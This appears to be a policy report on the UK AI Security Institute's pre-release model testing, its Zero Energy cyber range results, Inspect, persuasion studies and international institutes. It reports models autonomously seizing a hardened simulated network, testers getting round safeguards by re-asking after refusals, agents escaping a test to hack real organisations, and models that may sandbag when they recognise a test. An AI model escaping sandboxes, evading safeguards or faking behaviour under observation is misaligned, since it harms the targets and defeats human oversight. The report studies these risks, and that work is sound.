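An institute should ask for a minimum number of days, counted from when its testers have a working version. The EU's 20 days would be a reasonable opening request. But developers often keep changing a model until just before release, so testers who start a month early may examine something quite different from what customers get. One solution is a long test of a nearly finished version, followed by a short check of the final one. The institute should also keep access to the version it tested after the company has replaced it, so other researchers can repeat the work.

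Confidentiality has to protect both sides. AISI initially worried that companies would watch its tests, since a company that knew the questions could adjust its model to pass. TIME reports that the companies agreed not to keep logs of AISI's tests on their servers and not to make testers identify themselves. In return, AISI agreed not to enter classified information. Its testers ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. Irving argued that a model able to give detailed laboratory advice on the harmless virus could do the same for the dangerous one. This method tests general laboratory skill well, but it could miss a fact that applies only to the dangerous virus.

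The companies worry about leaks and about evaluators unintentionally carrying know-how from one developer to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest remedies that other industries already use, including non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and records of which files each visitor opened. Such records are hard to reconcile with AISI's wish for privacy. A company could keep them for its confidential documents, while the institute kept its own records of the tests and showed them to an agreed third party if someone suspected a leak.

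AISI tells the company about the problems it finds, and Xander Davies of the red team told The New York Times that companies try to fix them and report back. The company needs to hear quickly about any way round its safeguards, because publishing it before it is fixed would help criminals. But ministers and the security agencies should get the results at the same time. Otherwise the company can announce its own version of them, or launch the model, before anyone in government has read the report. The company should have a few days to correct errors of fact, but no right to approve the conclusions.

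AISI often does not publish its results or the company's response to them, citing security and intellectual property. Its decisions can look inconsistent from outside. When the British and American institutes tested o1 together, the American institute published an overview of its biology findings while AISI published none of its own, according to the US standards agency NIST. OpenAI evidently allowed one institute to publish on the subject, so AISI probably chose not to. It may have had good reasons, but readers could not check whether the two teams agreed.

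A new institute could reserve the right to publish a few basic facts about every test: the model, the dates, the kinds of access and the subjects covered. Publishing these would show the public which companies cooperate and let other experts judge how much weight a reassuring result deserves, without helping terrorists.

The memoranda do not cover what happens after a serious finding. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses that government testers found, and restructured its safeguards after they found a sophisticated way round them. But no published term obliges a company to fix what testers find, or to delay a release while it does.

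An advisory institute can at least ask for a written reply by a fixed date and a chance to test the fix. The institute and the company should agree in advance what counts as a serious problem, since a company is unlikely to accept a broad definition just before a launch. They should also agree which other governments the institute may warn. At Bletchley, governments planned to share results, as far as was safe, with countries where a model would be used, but a confidentiality clause could prevent this.

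### Why companies agree

Companies get expert help that they would struggle to buy. Anthropic values governments' knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and how attackers are likely to operate. It already pays members of the public to report flaws, and says this brings in many varied reports, while specialist teams find subtler flaws. AISI can use classified knowledge to decide which tests matter, although it can't type that knowledge into a company's model.

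Reputation is another reason for companies to give access. A company that wants to sell to banks or governments benefits from being able to say that independent experts have examined its model, even though AISI doesn't certify models as safe. Outside evaluation is also part of the EU's code of practice, so it is useful to the code's signatories for that reason too.

Giving access is a modest burden for a large company. Its staff have to set up accounts, protect its secrets and answer questions, often just before a launch, when they are busiest. A long test may also delay the release. Charnock and colleagues argue that the benefits probably outweigh this burden, and point out that companies already arrange outside assessments that no law requires. That is fair evidence that some testing suits companies, but they have been choosing how much to allow, so it doesn't show that they would accept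 as much as a government needs.

### Dependence and capture

Officials learned from the 2023 dispute over weights that they needed the companies' goodwill. TIME reports that they much preferred keeping the companies friendly to risking their access. Irving acknowledged that AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and said this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". Compulsory access would reduce the pressure to stay on good terms, but it would have the drawbacks of legal powers.

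The memoranda add to the pressure because they cover public services, data centres and support for start-ups as well as AISI, so a minister who falls out with a company over testing may put the rest at risk. The government and Google DeepMind declared that their memorandum would neither help nor harm the company when it competed for government contracts, but they included no similar assurance that a critical test result would leave the partnership unharmed.

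Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute and one of three civil society representatives at the Bletchley summit table, praised the testing commitments. But she warned of "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors", according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023). Testing could entrench the largest companies if they got regular attention from government experts and could advertise it, while smaller rivals had to wait. An institute can reduce this risk by choosing which models to test based on their capabilities and publishing its criteria.

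TIME gave the harshest view of AISI, writing that it could be seen as a "taxpayer-funded helper" to companies that release potentially dangerous products whenever they like. AISI's leaders reply that governments need their own experts if they want any say over AI. Jade Leung and Oliver Ilott wrote in 2024 that evaluations give governments evidence for deciding whether, when and how to intervene. Ian Hogarth called AI safety work "a global public good" and said that no company or country could succeed alone.

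This is a good case for employing testers, but it doesn't address the worry that they will be too gentle. AISI's published work is a better answer. In 2024 AISI and its American partner reported that people could routinely get round the safeguards of a version of Claude. Anthropic later gave both institutes deeper access, so at least some companies will evidently accept bad news. By May 2026 AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Google's Gemini.

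Outsiders still can't see what AISI has softened or withheld, but MPs could ask it, in private if necessary, which requests for access companies refused in the past year and which requests it decided not to make. An institute may appear to have excellent relations with companies because it has stopped asking for things they dislike. A series of reports describing only flaws the company had already fixed would also be a bad sign.

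### What open-weight models change

Once an open-weight model is released, AISI can study its internal activity, train it further and run it for as long as it likes without the developer's cooperation. The developer can't watch the tests or insist on seeing the results first. The model also stays the same, so another institute can repeat the work a year later.

An institute without access to unreleased models can fall back on open ones. The AI Security Institute found that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so it could still study fairly recent hacking abilities even if every American company shut it out. It could also train its staff to work with open models' weights, so that they would be ready if a company ever agreed to share its own. It would have to pay for the computers to run the models, which a company otherwise provides.

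But testers can't use an open model to find out how well another company's safeguards work, because many of those safeguards are separate filters on that company's servers. And even if closed models are only several months ahead of open ones, tests on open models would miss any ability that first appeared in the newest closed model.

An institute still needs the developer's permission to test an open-weight model before release. The case for early testing is stronger than for a closed model, because the developer can't recall an open-weight model once it is released. A new institute should therefore seek agreements with open-weight developers too, including those outside the United States, even though it will be able to download their models for free a few weeks later.

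## Testing models and acting on the results

AISI can find dangerous abilities in the newest models within days. In November 2026 it found that an unreleased OpenAI model could take over a well-defended simulated company network without human help. The effect of its findings is harder to establish. Some led to repairs or official advice, but others preceded decisions that companies or ministers might have made anyway.

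### One evaluation from start to finish

Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network that testers can attack safely. It shows how AISI works, from the choice of a threat to the final report.

AISI starts with an attack that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) agrees could cause serious harm, in this case an intruder taking control of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI then needs specialists who know how such a company protects itself. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarises AISI's technical report on the design. AISI built the range with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped to review its security. The network had separate corporate, management and research sections. Administrators had to use a dedicated workstation, the computers signed or encrypted their internal traffic, and security software watched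 for intruders. The work took five months, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

AISI used to rely more on "capture the flag" challenges, public puzzles in which a hacker breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and hardly represented the monitoring an attacker has to avoid.

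Once the task is ready, testers try to get the best performance out of the model, because a poor score may only mean that they gave it bad instructions or stopped it too early. For Zero Energy, AISI switched off the cyber safeguards and let the models work for many hours. Each model started on a computer with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no password for it. Without any hints from AISI, it had to recover the scrambled form of the password for the research section's main administrator account, which would give it control of the Windows computers there.

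Password recovery is easy to score because the model either recovers the password or fails. AISI repeats each test, since one success might be luck, and compares the results with a baseline. For Zero Energy, the baseline was an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. For The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack that AISI used earlier in 2026, it was an estimate of how long a human expert would need. Biology is harder to score because testers can't let a model make a pathogen, so they compare its written answers with those of scientists.

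AISI then tells the developer and ministers what it found. If testers get round a safeguard, the developer can change it and AISI can attack the new version. A hacking ability is harder to remove, because the skills a model needs to break into a network are also useful for repairing one. The developer can instead restrict who uses the model or add safeguards, and AISI then has to test whether those measures work.

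### Inspect, the testing software

AISI runs many of its evaluations with Inspect, which it built and released for free in May 2024. The institute described it as a software library for assessing specific capabilities of individual models.

A test in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset contains the questions or tasks, usually with the correct answers. The solver sets out how the model will attempt them, for instance whether it answers at once or can use tools over many steps. The scorer marks the result, either by comparing it with the correct answer or by using another model to grade it. Testers can change only the model, so they can run the same test on a closed OpenAI model and an open-weight one.

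Inspect can also run tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a model can run code without reaching the testers' own computers. Testers still have to check the isolation themselves, whatever software they use. In July 2026 AISI found that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations.

Ian Hogarth, then AISI's chair, hoped that free software would help governments, companies and academics to coordinate their work. Inspect saves a new institute from building its own system, and outsiders can check the code for mistakes. But testers still have to judge whether a task measures the danger they care about. An institute also has to keep its most sensitive tasks private, partly because a developer could train a model on them.

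### What the Zero Energy results show

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on the Zero Energy range took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, who leads AISI, wrote that his staff had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find. Zorz reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its previous ranges.

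Twelve successes in twelve runs is a strong result, but the sample is small. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is less certain because it leaves out runs that did not finish.

AISI listed many differences between its range and a real company:

- Security software ran automatically, but no person or AI system responded to the attack.
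- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly on the simulated computers.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small and had no real users or old, forgotten systems. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on.
- A mistake in the router's settings let a model disguise its traffic as coming from inside the network, so it could reach protected computers without first breaking into the outer ones.

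The router mistake weakens the result most, because AISI had tried to build a network with no easy way in and accidentally left one. But real networks are full of such mistakes, and a model that finds one is doing what a good hacker does. The lack of defenders also weakens the result, since a security team might notice an attack that lasts 15 hours.

The models could also be more capable than the results indicate. AISI said they might have performed better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is a separate and perhaps more urgent question for the police.

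Zero Energy is good evidence that these models can find and exploit unplanned weaknesses in a network with strong technical defences. It does not show how often they would succeed against an organisation whose staff were watching. It covers only one company's models, though AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the institute expects to test models from other developers.

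### How AISI measured the gap between open and closed models

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the two kinds of test used to estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months.

The first test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does. Eighteen needed some technical background, 25 needed one to three years' experience in cybersecurity, 19 needed three to ten years and eight needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt. In the second test, each model tried ten times to complete The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

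| Open-weight model | Short tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months earlier |

The headline range fits GLM-5.2 well but overstates DeepSeek V4-Pro's ability. On the long attack, V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new. AISI treated this test as weaker evidence because it has only a few cyber ranges. A model may also get stuck because it loses track of a long plan, not because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step.

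The open models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus, which might partly make up for the model being weaker. Safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers simply asked again.

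AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. A gap in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. In April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2 came out, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. AISI warned that it could not predict from its study whether open models would make the same jumps. Defenders may therefore have more or less than seven months to prepare for an open equivalent of Mythos.

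AISI and its American counterpart later tested another open-weight model, Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the new results fit the same pattern.

### The persuasion experiments

AISI also studies whether chatbots can change people's minds. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI and several universities published three experiments on this, with 76,977 participants, in *Science* in December 2025. People discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them, and the researchers compared their opinions with those of a control group. The study covered 707 issues, and the researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

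Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. These increases are relative, so if an ordinary model moved opinion by ten points on a 100-point scale, a 51% increase would raise that to about 15. Using a larger model or tailoring the argument to the person made less difference. The most persuasive models filled their answers with information, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

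These findings make chatbots that exploit personal data somewhat less of a worry. A political group with a modest open-weight model and some skill in training could be a greater concern than the group's size suggests. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study and were paying attention, whereas most voters can leave the conversation when a chatbot starts to argue about politics. The experiments measured opinions on issues, so they also can't show how many votes a chatbot would change.

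A study like this needs thousands of people and months of work. AISI could not repeat it in the few days before a model's release, so research on persuasion usually has to use models that are already public.

### The trend across areas of risk

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, brings together two years of tests.

| Area | Earlier result | Result by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
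| Chemistry and biology | Not given | Better than PhD-level experts at open-ended questions, laboratory instructions and solving problems with experiments |
| Cyber | Apprentice-level tasks in 2023 | First expert-level tasks, which usually require ten years' experience |
| Autonomy | Less than 5% success on hour-long software tasks in late 2023 | More than 40% |

The trend is in the same direction in every row, but the rows use different measures, so the table can't show which danger is growing fastest. Even with a model that beats a scientist at written questions, a terrorist would still need a laboratory and someone to do the physical work. The definition of a cyber apprentice has also changed, from less than a year's experience in the Trends Report to one to three years in the later study of open-weight models. AISI should keep such definitions fixed if it wants ministers to compare its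 results over time.

The report put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, based on outside data. AISI's own cyber tests showed a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. A model can be close to the frontier in general ability but further behind at hacking.

AISI also studied how people use AI, and found that people in Britain were turning to it for emotional support and that users were trusting AI agents with high-stakes tasks such as transferring assets. Capability tests would miss both, because the risk depends on how much people rely on the model as well as on what it can do.

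The report's figures for cyber and autonomy were soon out of date. A year after it described models completing their first expert-level tasks, two models took over a whole network that experts had designed to resist them.

### What followed from the findings

Some results have a well-documented effect, while for others the only evidence is that something happened afterwards.

| Finding | What happened next | Evidence of a link |
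|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards | Anthropic fixed some and restructured its safeguards | Strong: Anthropic credits the government testers |
| Faulty settings on AISI's own computing platform | AISI fixed several of them | Strong: AISI found and fixed them itself |
| Two models solved Zero Energy | The NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk | Strong: the NCSC referred to the result |
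| The same result | OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra its "Critical" rating for cyber | Unclear: OpenAI makes its own rating |
| AISI's letter of 29 November 2026 | Burnham called for international guardrails | Moderate: Burnham credited AISI and others |

Frontier models' ability to find security flaws worries ministers, but it has also made government computers safer. In one small case, AISI staff spent two weeks using the models to look for security mistakes in a test copy of their own research system. They found real problems and fixed them. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which coordinates the government's response to cyber threats, published a similar case study done with AISI.

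The NCSC responded to Zero Energy on the day AISI published it, warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the centre advised IT teams to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install security updates within hours. AISI's result clearly influenced this advice, which is an achievement for a testing body. After only a few days, it is too soon to know whether hospitals and companies followed it.

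The NCSC's evidence from real attacks is less dramatic. A week earlier, it had reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. But *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the centre as finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Attackers were using AI to work faster and spend less, often with cheap open models. For most organisations, the old advice about updates and passwords therefore still matters more than what AISI learned from a hardened range. Studying open-weight models also looks more relevant to current crime than Zero Energy does, though Zero Energy may be a better guide to the next year or two.

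Constantin reports that AISI's results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached the company's "Critical" threshold. AISI tested the newer model before its launch, so OpenAI may well have used the results, but the agreement doesn't show that AISI's results changed OpenAI's view.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

AISI's most prominent finding came in de Zoete and Burnikell's letter to the Prime Minister. They based their warning about AI improving itself on evidence that companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that this was speeding up development.

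The letter's warning about safety was firmer. According to The Straits Times, it said that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems. AISI was saying that nobody could yet show the techniques would work, not that they would fail. Its record supports this modest claim, since its testers had found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model they had examined. Their forecast that AI could outpace human control is more speculative.

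The day after he received the letter, Burnham asked AISI to publish it. The Prime Minister's Office announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and called for an international agreement on four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public.

Burnham was probably preparing to intervene before he received the letter. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of Britain's agenda for the G20, and he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the letter reached him. In the transcript that Byrne published, Burnham said his intervention had come from AISI, but also from conversations with the companies and with other leaders. The letter probably gave him a public and authoritative reason to intervene. AISI may have influenced him earlier in private, since his office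 also mentioned recent conversations with its staff.

Burnham's office cited another £500 million from the Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Budget came before the letter, so the money is not evidence that the letter had an effect. A fairer test of that effect will be whether the new committee changes anything AISI identified as a problem, such as the lack of reliable evidence for safety techniques.

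### Criticisms of the tests and AISI's replies

AISI tested the unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra for just four days, from 10 to 13 November. Twelve 15-hour runs would take more than a week one after another, so AISI must have run several at once. Testers can do that with a computer network, which they can copy, but not with experiments on people. AISI usually deals with limited testing time by presenting its results as a minimum and saying what more time or money might reveal. This doesn't help much when four days of testing find nothing.

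Critics can also object that AISI tests models in conditions the public never meets. Zero Energy is an obvious example, because OpenAI's customers use the model with its safeguards on. AISI acknowledged that its figures do not reflect public use, and it tests safeguards separately. In 2024 it accepted that many risks come from how people deploy a model rather than from the model itself, and it announced a programme to make society more resilient. There is still good reason to test without safeguards, because some attackers use open models, whose safeguards they can remove, and the NCSC says that others buy access to models from illegal resellers. But a minister needs to see both results together to judge how dangerous a product is today.

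The ranges have been easier to attack than most well-run networks. After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026, AISI said it could not be sure that the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the range had no active defenders and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy was partly a response to this problem. It added better defences but still had nobody to act on the alarms, nearly two years after Ghanem had described AISI's plans for more realistic monitoring. Adding a human security team to a future range would address the criticism better than listing more caveats.

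Secrecy is harder for outsiders to judge. AISI's usual reasons, security and intellectual property, clearly justify withholding instructions for attacking a hospital. For Zero Energy, it published a technical report with costs, run times and its own mistakes, as a good scientific body should. It has been less open about dangerous biology. Companies can also limit what outside testers publish. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

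Critics object to AISI's lack of power, which better testing can't fix. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra within about a week of AISI's test, and AISI could not have delayed it. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". AISI replies that it informs decisions and leaves others to make them, but no British body yet has the power to stop a release.

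A model that recognises a test might behave well only because it is being watched, or do a task badly on purpose. This matters most when the result is reassuring because the model behaved well or seemed unable to do something dangerous. It doesn't weaken the Zero Energy result, because a model can't fake a correct password. AISI reads models' written reasoning where companies allow it, and its control research assumes that a model might misbehave. These measures reduce the problem but don't solve it. The directors wrote frankly in their letter about the limits of current safety techniques in general, and ministers should be similarly cautious when a test finds no problem with a model's behaviour.

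### How to tell whether the tests still work

A test loses most of its value once every new model passes it, because an institute can no longer use it to tell ministers how fast the leading models are improving. AISI spent five months on a range that a model beat the first time staff used it, so an institute should start building the next test before any model has beaten the current one. Tests that no model can pass are also a problem, unless they record partial progress, as The Last Ones does with its 32 steps.

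An institute should also record when it told the company and ministers about each serious finding, what they did, and whether a second test confirmed the fix. It could publish the dates and outcomes without revealing the weakness. MPs could then see which companies act on findings and how long they take. They could also see if most findings led to nothing more than a meeting, or if the institute kept reporting the same weakness in one model after another.

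## Sharing the work with institutes in other countries

AISI shares its testing methods widely with similar bodies abroad, but it is more careful about sharing its results. It belongs to a network of ten members that has run three joint testing exercises and written a guide for evaluators. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in December 2026, and Burnham wants to use it to get an international agreement on AI.

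### Institutes outside Britain and the United States

Estimates of how many governments have followed Britain depend on what counts as an institute. An entry in the OECD's policy database, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), lists six countries that used AISI as a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries and say that Britain often helped set them up.

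The table leaves out the American institute. Most of the staff and budget figures date from each body's launch or first year.

| Body | Founded | Parent body | Main functions | Powers over companies | Staff and budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Writes testing guides, coordinates ministries | None | About 30 staff in 2025 |
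| Singapore, AI Safety Institute | May 2024, from a centre opened in 2022 | Nanyang Technological University | Research, testing methods | None | S$50 million for the original centre |
| Canada, AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Funds and carries out research | None | C$50 million over five years |
| South Korea, AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Testing, research, policy advice | None | About 30 staff planned |
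| France, INESIA | Early 2025 | Prime Minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Coordinates four existing bodies | None | No separate budget published |
| India, AI Safety Institute | Announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, in the electronics and IT ministry | Coordinates research by universities and others | None | Not published |
| Australia, AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Testing, advice to regulators | None | A$29.9 million |
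| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Can demand information and access, and impose fines | More than 125 staff |
| China, AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | None; an association of existing institutions | Represents Chinese researchers abroad, coordinates research | None | Not published |

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, October 2024) groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together. All three were technical government bodies with a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate, and their work centred on evaluations. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Innovation* quotes the researchers' view that these were the "first institutional models of AI governance" that several governments had adopted in similar form.

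The model has changed considerably since then. Britain and the United States have dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, and France never used the word. Araujo and colleagues reported a criticism that institutes might duplicate bodies a country already had. France and India chose to coordinate existing experts, which partly answers that criticism. The model's lack of regulatory power has changed least. Of the nine bodies in the table, only the EU AI Office can enforce a law.

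### Testing, coordinating and enforcing

South Korea's institute is fairly close to the British design, because its own staff test models and do research. Unlike AISI, it has a basis in law, the AI Basic Act, which has been in force since January 2026. Singapore put its institute in a university, which probably makes it easier to hire researchers and let them publish, but harder to work with secret intelligence.

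France's institute mostly coordinates the work of four other bodies: the national cybersecurity agency, a computer science research institute, a measurement laboratory and a government unit that analyses online platforms. A coordinator like this can start almost at once, and it doesn't have to compete with its partners for staff. But every expert still has another employer, so if a company offers access to a new model for five days, the people who know how to test it may all be busy.

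Canada's institute is partly a research funder, and Japan's has put much of its effort into guidance for businesses and coordination between ministries. This work is useful, but it would do little to help a minister who needs to know within days whether a new model can help make a pathogen. A government founding an institute should therefore ask how many people in a foreign institute run tests themselves before copying its design.

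The EU AI Office is the only one of these bodies whose requests a company can't refuse. Under the AI Act, it can require documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model if the documents are not enough. The Commission can request access to the model through an API or to its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

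The AI Office's legal right to examine models is much stronger than AISI's voluntary access, but it is meant for checking whether developers have obeyed the rules for models on the European market. AISI tries to find out what a model can do before its release, so a right to examine models after launch would not have helped it in September 2026, when it wanted to test Anthropic's model before launch.

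*The AI Safety Institute Network*, from the Centre for Future Generations, points out that the AI Office and Singapore's centre have a wider scope than most institutes, so they have to balance safety against innovation and the adoption of AI. Britain had the same problem when one department both promoted AI and tested it.

China's association is the hardest to compare with AISI. It includes leading universities and laboratories, but it is not a government testing team, so AISI has no obvious counterpart to contact about a dangerous Chinese model. Some contact happens outside government. Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*, reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing group, briefed OpenAI's staff in San Francisco in October. According to Concordia, American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing advanced AI development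 if the United States did the same.

### The international network

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, more than twenty countries affirmed the role of AI safety institutes (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). A smaller group, of ten countries and the EU, signed the Seoul statement, which announced a network to connect their institutes. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) notes that the signatories wanted "complementarity and interoperability" between institutes but set no specific goals or mechanisms for working together.

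The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Kenya did not sign the statement but joined that September. Germany and Italy signed it but did not become separate members. India and China are not members, although each has its own AI safety body.

Members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* lists the meeting's subjects as research, best practice in testing, and ways to include more countries and share knowledge with them. They also had the results of a first joint test to discuss.

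In November 2024, testers from Britain, the United States and Singapore examined Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and whether it invented facts when it should have relied on a document. They found that small differences in method could affect the scores. This matters because if two institutes report different scores for a model, their ministers need to know whether the institutes disagree about the model or just set up the test differently.

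In early 2025, Singapore and Japan led a test of two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts about topics such as crime and privacy. A language model graded the answers and people checked them. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and so did the automatic grading. A poor score in Telugu could therefore mean that the model was less safe in Telugu or that the grader was less accurate in it.

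The July 2025 exercise covered AI agents. Singapore led tests of whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, and Britain led tests of hacking. Members used public tasks with open and closed models. They mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, since an agent can take many routes through the same task. They did not try to rank the models.

Joint testing has helped improve testing methods, and the language exercise produced a result that Britain would have struggled to get alone. But all three exercises used models that were already public and tasks that were not secret, so the exercises don't show whether ten governments could test an unreleased model together in the week or less that companies often allow.

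### A new name and a narrower purpose

In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reported that Britain became its coordinator at the same time and that the new name reflected a "re-focus" on testing and evaluation methods.

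The two largest national members described the network's value differently. In its press release, DSIT (2025) wrote of making trust "the foundation of progress". NIST, the parent of the American institute, wrote about promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. The network's narrower purpose has probably helped to keep its members together, because governments that disagree about why they are testing AI can still agree on how to calculate an error margin.

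Members met in San Diego that month and agreed on principles, which the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it, report each test separately and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat it. They should give estimates of uncertainty and state the main findings in words policymakers can understand. Members did not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be, or on how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it.

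They met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document (NAAIMES, 2026). It focuses on automated evaluations because new evaluators will probably run these first. In these evaluations, software, often another language model, grades the model's answers. The guidance covers choosing a benchmark, making results comparable, getting realistic performance from the model and keeping proper logs.

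A guide for beginners is a modest achievement after 20 months, particularly when AISI's most worrying results now come from agents that work for hours. The members plan to cover agents next, but they will need to work faster, because a guide to testing them could be out of date within a year.

### What members can't share

An institute that tests an unreleased model usually holds it under a confidentiality agreement with the developer, so it can't share the model or the details of its safeguards with another institute unless the developer agrees. The developer may worry about how well the second institute protects confidential information, and the risk of a leak grows with every government that gets a copy.

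Institutes also don't share their most dangerous tests. The Canadian institute has argued for openness about what a test is for and how it works, with "selective disclosure" of the rest, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Canadian institute would withhold sensitive data on weapons and hacking, as well as successful ways round a model's safeguards. This rule is sensible, but it means members can share less about the risks that worry them most than about other risks.

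Differences in mandate also make sharing harder. If AISI gave the EU AI Office a report on a weak safeguard, the Commission might use it as evidence in an investigation. A company that had volunteered its model to AISI would feel cheated, and might not volunteer the next one. An institute that mainly funds research has few results of its own to trade, so it depends on the goodwill of members that have more.

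Security clearances are another barrier. An AISI tester with British clearance can't assume that a colleague at a Singapore university or in a Kenyan ministry is allowed to hear the same briefing. AISI can share methods with everyone and publish what is safe, but it needs separate agreements with a few close allies to share sensitive results.

Members could check whether the network is working by counting how often one institute's finding led another institute to run a test or warn its government. If the network has produced only meetings and guides, it has become a professional association. That would still be useful, but ministers should not rely on it in an emergency.

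### Choices for a smaller country

A country with a small budget can build a full testing body, specialise, pool its staff with neighbours or rely on an ally's results.

A full testing team is expensive. AISI reports funding of £66 million a year. Canada's C$50 million over five years is less than a tenth of that per year, and Australia's total announced funding is about a quarter of what AISI gets in one year. Money may not be enough, because a company preparing a launch has little reason to give early access to a government with a small market and testers it hasn't heard of. A country that wants its own full team should start with open-weight models, which it can test without asking a company for access.

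Specialising is better value. Singapore has done this well, leading joint work on languages and writing about how to test complete AI systems in realistic conditions. A small country is often the best place to test safeguards in its own language, and larger institutes will want the results. But specialising leaves gaps, so a government whose institute studies only language and fraud still needs someone to explain a report on biological weapons.

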